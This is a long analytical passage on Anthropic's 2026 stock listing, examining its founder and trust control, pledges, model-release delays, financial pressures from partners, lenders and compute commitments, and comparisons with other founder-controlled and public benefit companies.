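Anthropic set up the fund as a wholly owned limited liability company, which it says allows more flexibility than a charity would. It has ruled out using the fund's stock for lobbying or political donations. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support. As sole owner, Anthropic controls the fund unless it has signed some of that control away. Anthropic's board therefore probably has the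 final say over gifts, and public shareholders have no vote on them.

A US charity must use its assets for charitable purposes, and a state attorney general can sue it if it does not. A private foundation must also pay out about 5% of its assets each year. Anthropic's fund is not a charity, so it could hold its shares for decades without giving anything away. Shareholders are best placed to object, but they would gain if Anthropic cancelled the fund's shares, because each remaining share would carry a larger claim on profits. The fund is very unlikely to sue its owner.

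The fund is a promise to share wealth and does little for safety. Its value rises as Anthropic grows, so anyone who wanted to maximise its gifts would have a reason to favour growth over delay.

### The founders' pledges

Fortune (2026) reported that all seven co-founders had pledged by June to donate 80% of their wealth. Eighty percent of their Anthropic stock is about 1.34 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic says that the fund and earlier pledges together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit. Most of these shares come from the founders and the fund, and the rest presumably from employees.

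A general promise to give to good causes is very hard to enforce in the United States, because no particular charity can claim the money. Courts are more willing to enforce a signed agreement with a named charity, especially if the charity has already spent money because it was counting on the gift. Unless the founders have made agreements like that, they could give late, give less than they promised, or give to organisations they control, and the main penalty would be public embarrassment.

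The pledges might also reduce the profit motive less than they seem to. A founder who plans to give away 192 million shares would have $15.9 billion to donate at $83 a share, and half that if the price halved. A founder who cares about the causes would still want a high share price, perhaps more than one who had enough to live on and gave nothing away.

### Choices that cost Anthropic money

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission. In the oldest well-known example, Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, saying it wanted more safety testing and did not want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became the best-known company in the field. Anthropic's delay was voluntary and probably very expensive. But it was then a small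 research company with hardly any customers, so its managers faced little of the pressure that managers of a public company face.

The 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence about political pressure. Anthropic would not let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, defence secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned the company under two laws meant to keep risky suppliers out of government supply chains, as *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports. The sanctions threatened Anthropic's government work and its business with other military contractors.

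Anthropic sued, and on 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation, according to a timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ruling protects Anthropic from punishment for its position, but it doesn't oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude. Anthropic had kept to its terms for months without knowing whether it would win, which makes the dispute the strongest evidence that it will accept a loss on principle. But the dispute was about how customers may use a model, and a company can hold firm on that while developing new models as fast as it can.

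Anthropic naturally talks about the times it chose caution over speed. A fair record would also include the times it did the opposite, but outsiders rarely hear about those. The clearest public example of Anthropic choosing speed is its removal of the pause commitment.

### Criticism from former staff and the safety movement

Some of Anthropic's former allies now think the company is part of the danger. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement. The protesters included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September and warned that Anthropic was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company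 to get everyone killed".

Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company also told Nolan that Anthropic had sometimes struggled to keep its cautious culture as it grew from a group of safety researchers to more than 5,000 people. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told NPR that the new wealth of so many employees would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, and most probably still have a lot to lose if the share price falls. But an employee who has already made a few million dollars can more easily afford to resign in protest.

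A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision and had sought to create "a race to the top on safety". Amodei explains this idea in his November essay. He says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits choose the company over its competitors for that reason, and the competitors then copy the practice to attract staff. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

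The critics and Anthropic therefore disagree mainly about which effect is larger. The laws that built on policies like Anthropic's are evidence for Amodei's view, because they show that one company's practice can spread. The critics can reply that Anthropic weakened its policy after others had followed it. Coxon's objection goes further, because a company could keep every promise about safeguards and still be building something too dangerous to build.

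### The first delay after the listing

Eleven days after his vow, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him saying the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". No law required the delay, and Anthropic did not wait for its competitors to agree to a similar one. Mowshowitz's reading of October therefore looks slightly too pessimistic now.

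However, the delay tested the vow at little cost to Anthropic. Kreps told Ortutay before the listing that the real test would come when public benefit became costly. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $7.8 billion of revenue in six weeks. If the new model would have increased that by a tenth, the delay would cost less than $0.8 billion in sales, or under 0.1% of the company's value at the offering price. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the news, so Amodei did not have to resist angry investors. Investors may have thought that a hacking scandal would cost more than a short wait.

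The delay also covers less than the vow. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general release. That does not by itself stop Anthropic from training the next model or using the finished one in its own research, where recursive self-improvement would happen.

In its roadmap of 19 October, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a separate policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework would bind Anthropic more tightly than Amodei's speech if it set out what would make the company slow its training and who besides its own managers would decide whether that had happened.

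## Where can pressure come from if shareholders cannot outvote the founders?

The founders can win any general vote, but Anthropic still has to pay for computing power, satisfy its customers and keep its staff. It has committed to spend $900.9 billion by 2045, mostly on computing, and reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Delaying a model reduces revenue but leaves most costs unchanged. But the listing raised enough cash to pay for a delay of several months.

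### Business partners that own stock

Amazon and Google each own more of Anthropic than the seven founders combined. Amazon has 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google has 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as cited in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). At the offering price, these stakes are worth about $160 billion and $147 billion.

Both companies hold non-voting Class N stock. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the totals at 5.64 billion Class N shares and 7.73 billion Class A shares, so about 42% of the company is non-voting. Because Class N shares carry no votes, the founders' Class A stock brings them to about 61% of the general vote.

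Amazon's stake seems to exceed the 12% cap that Rijo found in the exhibits, but it may not if the percentage is calculated from a total that includes stock Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Amazon owns about 1.93 billion shares, which would be 12% of the company if Anthropic issued the roughly 2.85 billion shares it might owe under options and stock awards.

Several partners have also agreed to provide more money if Anthropic meets certain conditions.

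| Partner | Stock | Further funding | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% of the company | $15 billion left in July 2026 | Milestones for computing capacity |
| Google | 13.4%, including about $10 billion bought at the listing | $10 billion | Can include revenue targets |
| AMD | $2.5 billion bought at the listing | Up to $2.5 billion | Delivery and deployment of AMD's chips |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion bought at the listing | Up to $42 billion in loans | Only for chip rent |
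| Nvidia | About $10 billion bought at the listing | None reported | |

Google's funding condition creates the most direct pressure to grow. Rijo reports that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. By the time of the listing, $20 billion of Google's financing remained, and Google's share purchase reduced that to $10 billion. If Anthropic delayed a model and missed a target, it could lose some of this money as well as sales of the model. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to missing one.

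The listing weakened this pressure. Zinner points out that Google and AMD paid $12.5 billion at the closing that Anthropic would otherwise have received only after meeting conditions. The $10 billion still available from Google is less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised. According to an Amazon filing that AllMind quotes, the facility for Amazon's remaining money expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", which would be May 2029 if the listing counts as one.

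Partners have more power as suppliers, because Anthropic cannot train or run Claude without chips. In April, Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of additional computing capacity from 2027, but only if Anthropic continued to perform well commercially, according to Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027*. A long delay could therefore leave the company without some of the computing power it needs for later models.

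Google profits as a shareholder and supplier when Anthropic grows, but it also sells Gemini, which competes with Claude. Zinner cautions that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### Broadcom and other lenders

Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, which Anthropic cannot draw as cash. Instead, an Anthropic subsidiary can pay part of the quarterly rent it owes Broadcom for chips by issuing notes, or written promises to repay.

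Rijo reports that a note carries 9% annual interest in normal conditions, or 13% if Anthropic issues it during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic doesn't pay the interest in cash each quarter. Broadcom adds it to the debt, which then earns interest too. If $10 billion of notes stayed unpaid for five years, the debt would grow to:

- $10 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)²⁰ ≈ $15.6 billion at 9%
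- $10 billion × (1 + 0.13 ÷ 4)²⁰ ≈ $19.0 billion at 13%

The notes could cover about a third of a five-year, $125.2 billion chip lease, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. They can also convert into Anthropic shares, though the published contract omits several conversion prices.

This loan could make a short delay easier, because Anthropic could postpone some rent while its revenue was low. But KSL reports that certain payment or performance defaults could make much of the lease due at once and limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. "Performance" probably means doing what the contract requires, not reaching a level of sales. If so, delaying a model would not itself be a default, but missing a payment for lack of cash could be.

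Other lenders also depend on Anthropic's rent. In October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a $63 billion transaction to buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. All except Blackstone also helped sell Anthropic's shares to the public. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes another company that bought Google chips to lease to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that company's debt, which totals about $35 billion.

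Lenders may not want Anthropic to take more risks. They normally receive fixed payments, so they gain little if profits rise sharply but could lose a lot if a dangerous model ruined the company. They would probably accept a careful delay as long as Anthropic kept paying its rent. Broadcom also has reason to negotiate before demanding immediate payment, because it expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027 and has guaranteed some of the debt behind Anthropic's chips.

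### Spending commitments

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the expected dates for these costs. In the table, the $451.6 billion expected before the end of 2030 is assumed to include the first year's $70.7 billion.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | About $117 billion |
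| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | About $30 billion |

Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and the private placement after fees and expenses. This would cover more than a year and a half of commitments at first, but only about one year's worth from October 2027. Adding Mowshowitz's October figure of $131 billion for the company's cash would bring the total to about $248 billion.

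Anthropic expects to pay most of its bills from revenue, so revenue must grow quickly. Sacra, a research firm, reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter and earned $1.72 in revenue for each dollar it spent on them. Anthropic's commitments for the following year average $17.7 billion a quarter. If all of that were computing expense, the company would need about $30 billion in revenue a quarter to keep the same ratio.

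Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has committed to spend on compute. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that business customers who pay by usage provided about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.3 billion in first-half revenue. Many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in future contracted revenue. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

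Anthropic may not have to pay all of the $900.9 billion. Of an earlier total of $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion depended on conditions or came with termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes three cloud companies minimum payments even if it uses none of the capacity: Google is due $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. These payments fall due as the three companies deliver the capacity, so Anthropic could pay later if a data centre were delayed, but not if a Claude model were delayed.

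Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its spending around a low-growth forecast near the 10th percentile, which means it expects demand to exceed the forecast about nine times in ten. The margin of safety may be smaller than this suggests, because the forecast probably assumes that Anthropic keeps releasing competitive models.

### What a three-month delay would cost

Suppose Anthropic postpones its leading model by three months and its computing bills do not change. Suppose also that its existing models would bring in $17.0 billion a quarter if no customers left, the same as in the third quarter of 2026. The cost of the delay then depends on how much revenue the new model would have added and whether existing customers leave.

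| Assumption | Revenue lost | Compared with the $117 billion raised |
|---|---|---|
| The model would have added 10% to revenue | $1.7 billion | 1.5% |
| The model would have added 30% | $5.1 billion | 4.4% |
| As above, and customers worth 10% of existing revenue leave for a year | $11.9 billion | 10.2% |

Anthropic could afford all three, but the second case would cost more than twice its average quarterly operating cash flow in 2026, which was about $2.2 billion. If Anthropic's revenue had doubled by the time of the delay, each loss would double too.

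The estimate leaves out effects that could make the loss smaller or larger. Some customers would wait and buy the new model later, and Anthropic could use spare computing power for research or safety tests. But a competitor could win large contracts during the three months, and investors might conclude that Anthropic would grow more slowly for years. A 5% fall in the share price would erase about $55 billion of market value, more than ten times the lost revenue in the second case. Employees' shares would lose value, though Anthropic itself would not have to pay that sum.

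### Employees' stock

NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion of equity, an average of almost $44 million each. Early employees probably own far more than recent hires. Employees have only a limited vote through Class E stock, but they can object to a decision, sell their shares or resign.

Most holders cannot sell all their shares immediately. Before an IPO, existing shareholders usually accept a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period. MarketWatch lists the first dates on which holders can sell.

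| Date | Shares newly available for sale |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

The first group of shares belonged to directors, officers, employees and consultants other than the founders, including people who had already left. The later groups include both Class A and Class N stock, so they are not only employees' shares. More shares become available about every two weeks after each earnings report until all the lock-ups end. Michael Kramer, a fund manager writing for MarketWatch, expects the price to fall if holders sell.

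An employee who plans to sell on one of these dates has reason to want good news beforehand. Anthropic still announced its six-week delay about two weeks before 15 December, which is modest evidence that it will not time safety decisions to suit sellers. The shares rose on that announcement, so employees had little reason to complain.

A falling share price also makes it more expensive to pay employees in stock. An award of 12,000 shares is worth about $1 million at $83 a share. If the price fell by a quarter, the award would be worth about $750,000, and Anthropic would have to add 4,000 shares to restore its original value, which would dilute other shareholders. If Anthropic added none, a competitor could more easily hire the employee away.

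A fall in the share price would hurt new recruits most, because people who received stock years ago would still have large gains. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes a similar risk at Cerebras, a chip company whose shares fell sharply in the six months after its IPO, hurting employees who had kept theirs. On 24 November, their fourth day of trading, Anthropic's shares closed at $81.91, below the offering price.

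The founders' wealth depends on the same share price. By that close, each founder's stake had lost about $7 billion on paper since the first trade at $111.50. But each had also sold 3,378,378 shares at $83, for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). They do not need a high share price to live comfortably. It matters more for funding the donations they have pledged and for keeping the employees they need to run the company.

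### Does the listing make it easier to wait?

Tallarita of Harvard expects investors to pressure Anthropic if safety decisions hurt its profits, while Amodei says the company's stronger finances increase its resolve.

Amodei has the better argument if the delay lasts only a few months. Before the listing, Anthropic depended on private funding rounds, and investors who disliked a delay could refuse to invest more. It now has enough cash to absorb even the worst case in the three-month example without asking them for money.

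A long slowdown would be much harder. If revenue stayed at $17.0 billion a quarter, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year. From October 2027, its commitments would average about $117 billion a year, leaving an annual gap of $49 billion before it paid any staff. The money from the listing would cover that gap for a little over two years. Revenue would probably fall, because customers could move to competitors' newer models.

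Anthropic could reduce this pressure by signing more contracts that it can end early. It rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and Cape Fear Advisors report that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. But cancelling at the start of a three-month delay would save nothing until the delay was over, and SpaceX could also withdraw capacity that Anthropic needed. Short contracts can be expensive too. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term computing.

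## How have similar structures worked at other companies?

Founders with special voting rights have usually kept them for as long as they liked, and investors in their companies have on average done no worse than other investors. There is less evidence about boards set up to restrain a company, and the best-known case, the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, went badly.

Palantir, Meta, the New York Times Company and OpenAI each share a feature with Anthropic.

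| Company | Who elects the board | What ends the control | Who can overrule the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | All shareholders, but three founders have just under half the vote | The end of the founders' voting agreements, at the latest when the last founder dies | Other shareholders, if nearly all of them vote together |
| Meta | All shareholders, but Mark Zuckerberg has 60.8% of the vote | Zuckerberg selling or converting enough of his high-vote shares | No other shareholder |
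| New York Times Company | A family trust controls the election of nine directors; public shareholders elect four | The end of the family trust, or a sale of its high-vote shares | No public shareholder |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | No fixed date | The foundation's safety committee on model releases; state attorneys general on the promises made to them |
| Anthropic | The Trust fills four seats and the founders control three | For the founders, too few of them remaining; for the Trust, no fixed date | All seven founders, with a majority of voting shareholders, can end the Trust |

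### Palantir: votes that adjust

The Information called Anthropic's plan for the Class F share "Palantir-style". Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, also has Class F stock for its founders Alexander Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel, who decide by majority how to vote it.

The two companies calculate the votes differently. Palantir's Class F stock tops up the votes the founders already have until they reach 49.999999% of the total. In February 2026 their other shares carried about 22% of the vote, according to Palantir. If all the votes outside Class F come to 100, the Class F stock needs F votes, where:

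(22 + F) ÷ (100 + F) ≈ 0.5, so F ≈ 56

The Class F stock then has about 36% of all votes. If the founders sold half their other shares, the Class F stock's share of the votes would rise to about 44% and the founders' total would not change. Anthropic's Class F share always has 50.1% of the votes, and the founders' Class A shares bring their total to about 61%.

Palantir's founders stay just under half of the vote, so the company is not a "controlled company" and must follow Nasdaq's ordinary rules on independent directors. Its charter also requires 55% of the vote for most takeovers, so the founders need some support from other shareholders to approve one. Either an independent committee or two-thirds of the vote must approve any deal worth more than $50 million between a founder and the company.

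Anthropic's terms are stricter than Palantir's in other ways. A Palantir founder can leave the company and still help direct the Class F stock, and a single remaining founder could direct all of it. The youngest founder was 43 at the end of 2025, so the arrangement could last for decades. The founders must together hold 100 million shares or similar securities, about 4% of the company, but that minimum falls as founders leave the arrangement. If only Cohen remained, it would be about 12 million, or 0.5%.

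Palantir's work for the US government has tested how much outsiders can influence a company that insiders control. The New York City Comptroller's office could not win a vote there, so it had to ask the company for a human rights risk assessment. Its *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* argues that insider control puts particular responsibility on the independent directors.

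### Meta: one founder with ten votes a share

Zuckerberg has a more common kind of founder control. He owns nearly all of Meta's Class B stock, which has ten votes a share, while the public's Class A stock has one. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that this gives him 60.8% of the vote with about 13.5% of the shares.

Zuckerberg's control depends more on his stake in the company than the Anthropic founders' control depends on theirs, because high-vote shares like his normally lose their extra votes when the owner sells them. Based on April 2026 share counts, he would lose his voting majority after selling about 111 million of his 342 million Class B shares, roughly a third.

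Mark Zuckerberg has promised Meta shares to good causes without giving up their votes. He holds many of the shares through companies belonging to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, his family's philanthropic organisation, and controls how those companies vote.

Control by one person is also simpler than control by seven. Zuckerberg decides alone how to cast his votes at Meta, whereas Dario Amodei needs the support of three other founders to direct the Class F share. Eleven of the twelve people Meta nominated to its board in 2026 were independent under Nasdaq's rules, but Zuckerberg had enough votes to replace any of them if they disagreed with him. Anthropic's founders have no such power over the Trust's directors.

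### The New York Times Company: a family trust

The New York Times Company is the closest precedent for splitting a board between those who protect a company's mission and public shareholders. Its public shareholders own Class A stock and elect four of the 13 directors. Class B holders elect the other nine, and the Ochs-Sulzberger family's trust controls that class to protect editorial independence, according to Quartr's *The New York Times Company (NYT) Proxy Filing summary* (2026).

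Very little stock is enough for voting control at The New York Times Company. Its *2025 Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) counts 780,724 Class B shares and 160.5 million Class A shares, so Class B is less than 0.5% of the total. Class B holders also cast the advisory vote on executive pay, and in April 2026 The New York Times Company (2026) reported 754,431 votes in favour and none against.

The family has controlled the company since it went public in the late 1960s, through the collapse of print advertising and several investor campaigns. Public shareholders have had some influence through their four board seats, which Anthropic's public shareholders do not have. In 2008 the company accepted two directors proposed by the hedge fund Harbinger and its partner Firebrand, which had bought a large part of the Class A stock. The two directors could argue for change in the boardroom, but the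 family kept its majority.

Other newspaper families have given up control. The Bancroft family had most of the votes at Dow Jones, publisher of the Wall Street Journal, and long refused to sell. In 2007 Rupert Murdoch offered about 65% more than the market price, and enough family members accepted for the sale to go through. Anthropic's founders could profit from a similar offer through their Class A shares, but they would normally need the board's approval to sell the company. The trustees could not profit because they own no stock.

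### OpenAI's failed dismissal of its chief executive

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. Its directors had no duty to maximise profits, and investors could not vote to remove them. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. He returned four days later.

The directors had the legal right to do this, and no court reversed their decision. But more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted for the dismissal, signed too. Many employees also stood to lose money if OpenAI collapsed, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued it at about $86 billion.

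The board could have refused to give in, but the company might then have had few staff left. So investors and employees had more power over the outcome than the board, even though only the board had votes.

The crisis is limited evidence of what happens when a board acts for safety. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened, and that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The board might also have done better if it had chosen a successor whom employees trusted and given more warning to Microsoft, which heard of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

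Anthropic's Trust would face some of the same difficulties if its directors dismissed Dario Amodei. Google and Amazon could offer jobs to staff who left, as Microsoft did. Anthropic depends less on its investors for cash than OpenAI did, but its shares trade every day, so employees would immediately see how much a dispute lowered the share price.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Its investors had previously agreed to limits on their profits, but now own ordinary equity. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company. Stokel-Walker reports that an agreement with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company.

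The foundation therefore has more power over its board than Anthropic's Trust has, but also more reason to care about profit, because its stake will pay for its charitable work. Ellen Aprill, an emerita tax law professor at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement was better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants. But many people sit on both boards, and she thought it would be "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

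OpenAI has tried to reduce that problem on its safety committee. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. The committee can stop a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Normally, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough, after advice from an internal group.

A committee that can delay a release addresses one weakness that the 2023 crisis exposed. At the time, directors who objected to a model had few formal ways to act short of replacing managers. Delaying a release is less risky, because employees are less likely to resign over a late product than over the loss of their chief executive. Anthropic's board could vote to give its own safety and risk committee the same authority.

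The California agreement also gives a public official a reason to check what OpenAI does. Anthropic's Trust has no similar arrangement. However, an attorney general may know little about an unreleased model, and Aprill warned that outsiders find it hard to judge how well such companies are governed because the companies publish so little.

### Other listed public benefit corporations

Anthropic is by far the most valuable public benefit corporation to list. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Few earlier public benefit corporations offer much guidance, because most listed in 2020 or later and many are small.

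Investors have not generally opposed public-benefit status. In 2021, shareholders of Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, approved its conversion with about 99% of the votes cast. Veeva was already very profitable, so the company was not asking them to give up much.

Laureate Education shows how little public benefit status constrains a company when investors want it to change. Laureate ran private universities in many countries and listed as a public benefit corporation in 2017. Its managers later decided that the stock market undervalued the company, sold most of the universities and returned much of the money to shareholders. They could argue that the buyers would look after the students, and the balancing duty gave nobody an easy way to prove them wrong.

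The clearest retreats come from just outside this group:

- Etsy, the online marketplace, listed in 2015 with a B Corp certificate, a private label for companies that meet social and environmental standards. Investors demanded lower costs in 2017. The board replaced the chief executive, the company cut jobs, and Etsy gave up the certificate instead of becoming a public benefit corporation, as the certifier required.
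- Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which was private, dropped its benefit status under Nevada law in 2024, about a year after its founding. It made no public announcement.

Etsy's investors had ordinary votes, and its directors knew they could lose their seats. Anthropic's founders are much safer from an investor campaign to remove them. xAI is closer to Anthropic's main risk, because the people in control gave up the public-benefit commitment themselves.

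### How dual-class shares have performed

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has counted dual-class listings in the United States since 1980. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, finds that 37 of the 90 operating companies that listed in 2025 (41%) had more than one class of shares, compared with 10% over the whole period. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in 2025, 15 had more than one class.

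Founder-controlled companies account for most of the growth in dual-class listings. Aggarwal, Eldar and colleagues (2021) studied nearly 6,000 listings and found that dual-class companies controlled by founders rose from 3% of all listings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019. Founders got more control when private investors had more money to offer, because founders could then threaten to keep their companies private. Anthropic fits this pattern, since it raised $65 billion from private investors less than six months before it listed.

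Ritter also measures what investors earned from each company's first-day closing price over the next three years, or until the company stopped trading. The table compares the average return with the whole market and with companies of similar size and valuation.

| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Three-year return | Against the market | Against similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
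| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

These figures are evidence against the idea that shares with weak voting rights are usually a bad investment, but they do not show that founder control caused the higher returns. Founders of the most promising companies can insist on extra votes, so companies with dual-class structures may have been stronger to begin with. A few very successful companies can also raise an average substantially.

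A research review described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) found that dual-class companies had lower market valuations on average, but better operating results and returns at least as high as those of similar companies. One explanation is that buyers pay less for shares with weak votes, and the lower price makes up for the weaker votes. Anthropic's investors knew about the Class F share when they paid $83, so they should expect to lose from it only if the founders use it in ways that hurt investors more than the market assumed.

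### Does founder control lose value with age?

Three years may be too short for the main drawback to appear. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026), a survey of the research, describes two studies that followed companies for longer.

Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) matched 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies in the same industry that had similar assets and profits and listed within two years of them. They compared the companies by Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. At the end of the year of listing, Tobin's q averaged 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for the single-class ones, a premium of about 14%. After adjusting for other differences, the premium lasted for six years. From the seventh year, Tobin's q was about 0.2 lower for the dual-class companies.

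The early premium came from companies run by founders under 49. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' votes and their ownership had widened. On average, that gap grew from 15 to 23 percentage points over eight years, as insiders sold shares but kept their votes.

Kim and Michaely (2019) found a similar pattern in 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. Young ones were worth about 9% more than comparable single-class companies, but they lost the advantage as they aged, and their profit margins and innovation declined too. Mature companies' stock prices rose by 4.4% when they announced that they would give all shares equal votes, but the same announcement had no effect on young companies' stock prices.

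Adams and Ferreira are cautious about both studies because companies choose their own share structures, and they consider the overall evidence on value inconclusive. They also find no sign that chief executives of dual-class companies keep their jobs longer once acquisitions are taken into account. In a study of 79 dual-class companies by Aran, Broughman and Pollman, boards replaced the chief executive, or the chief executive resigned, in about 7.0% of years, compared with 7.6% at similar single-class companies. The dual-class companies were half as likely to be bought, so extra votes seem to protect founders from takeovers more than from their own boards.

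### Should founder control have an end date?

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made the best-known case for putting an end date on founders' extra voting power in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accept that a founder may be the best person to lead a young company, but argue that markets and technology change, founders age, and the skills that built a company may not suit it 20 years later. Founders also often sell shares, so they lose less money from their own mistakes.

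Bebchuk and Kastiel do not expect founders to give up control when it stops being useful. If Anthropic's founders had given away 80% of their stock, and ending their control would raise the company's value by 5%, or about $55 billion, they would together gain about $1.4 billion but lose control of the general vote. Other shareholders would gain more than $53 billion but could not end the founders' control themselves. Kim and Michaely followed dual-class companies that listed in 1994–2015 and found that only 15% had moved to equal votes by the end of the study.

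Their remedy is a time-based sunset, which ends the special votes after a set period unless shareholders outside the controlling group renew them. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds and other investors, recommends seven years. Investors made the same request in a 2026 proposal at Meta. They said that 88% of outside shareholders had supported equal votes the year before, blamed Zuckerberg's control for weak oversight, and cited a $190 million settlement over privacy failures.

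Meta's board replied that its structure lets managers concentrate on the long term. Founders generally argue that investors who can replace them will demand quick results and abandon expensive projects too early. A fixed date for ending founder control may arrive halfway through such a project, and investors who want a change can wait for it.

Anthropic's founders could add that an expiry date chosen in 2026 might fall when the company's models are most dangerous and caution is most expensive. Class A holders would then vote on whether to renew a structure designed to protect other people at their own expense.

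This argument is weaker because the Class F share is not Anthropic's only protection. After a seven-year sunset, the Trust would still choose most of the board, and investors could not end the Trust on their own if doing so still required all seven founders' consent. Anthropic could therefore have accepted an end date for the founders' votes without giving up its mission, and could have let the trustees, instead of Class A holders, decide on any extension.

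Anthropic's existing sunset does little to address Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument, because it depends on founders leaving and they can avoid it by staying. Kim and Michaely found that two-thirds of dual-class companies had some kind of sunset, but that controllers could usually avoid triggering it.

### How well does this evidence fit Anthropic?

Most companies in these studies were far smaller than Anthropic. A company worth $500 million that grows tenfold is worth $5 billion, but Anthropic would have to reach about $11 trillion to do the same. Ritter's average return for technology companies is therefore a poor forecast for Anthropic's shares. Meta and Alphabet are closer in size today, but they were much smaller when they listed. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at a value of $1.77 trillion, but its record is too short to be a useful comparison.

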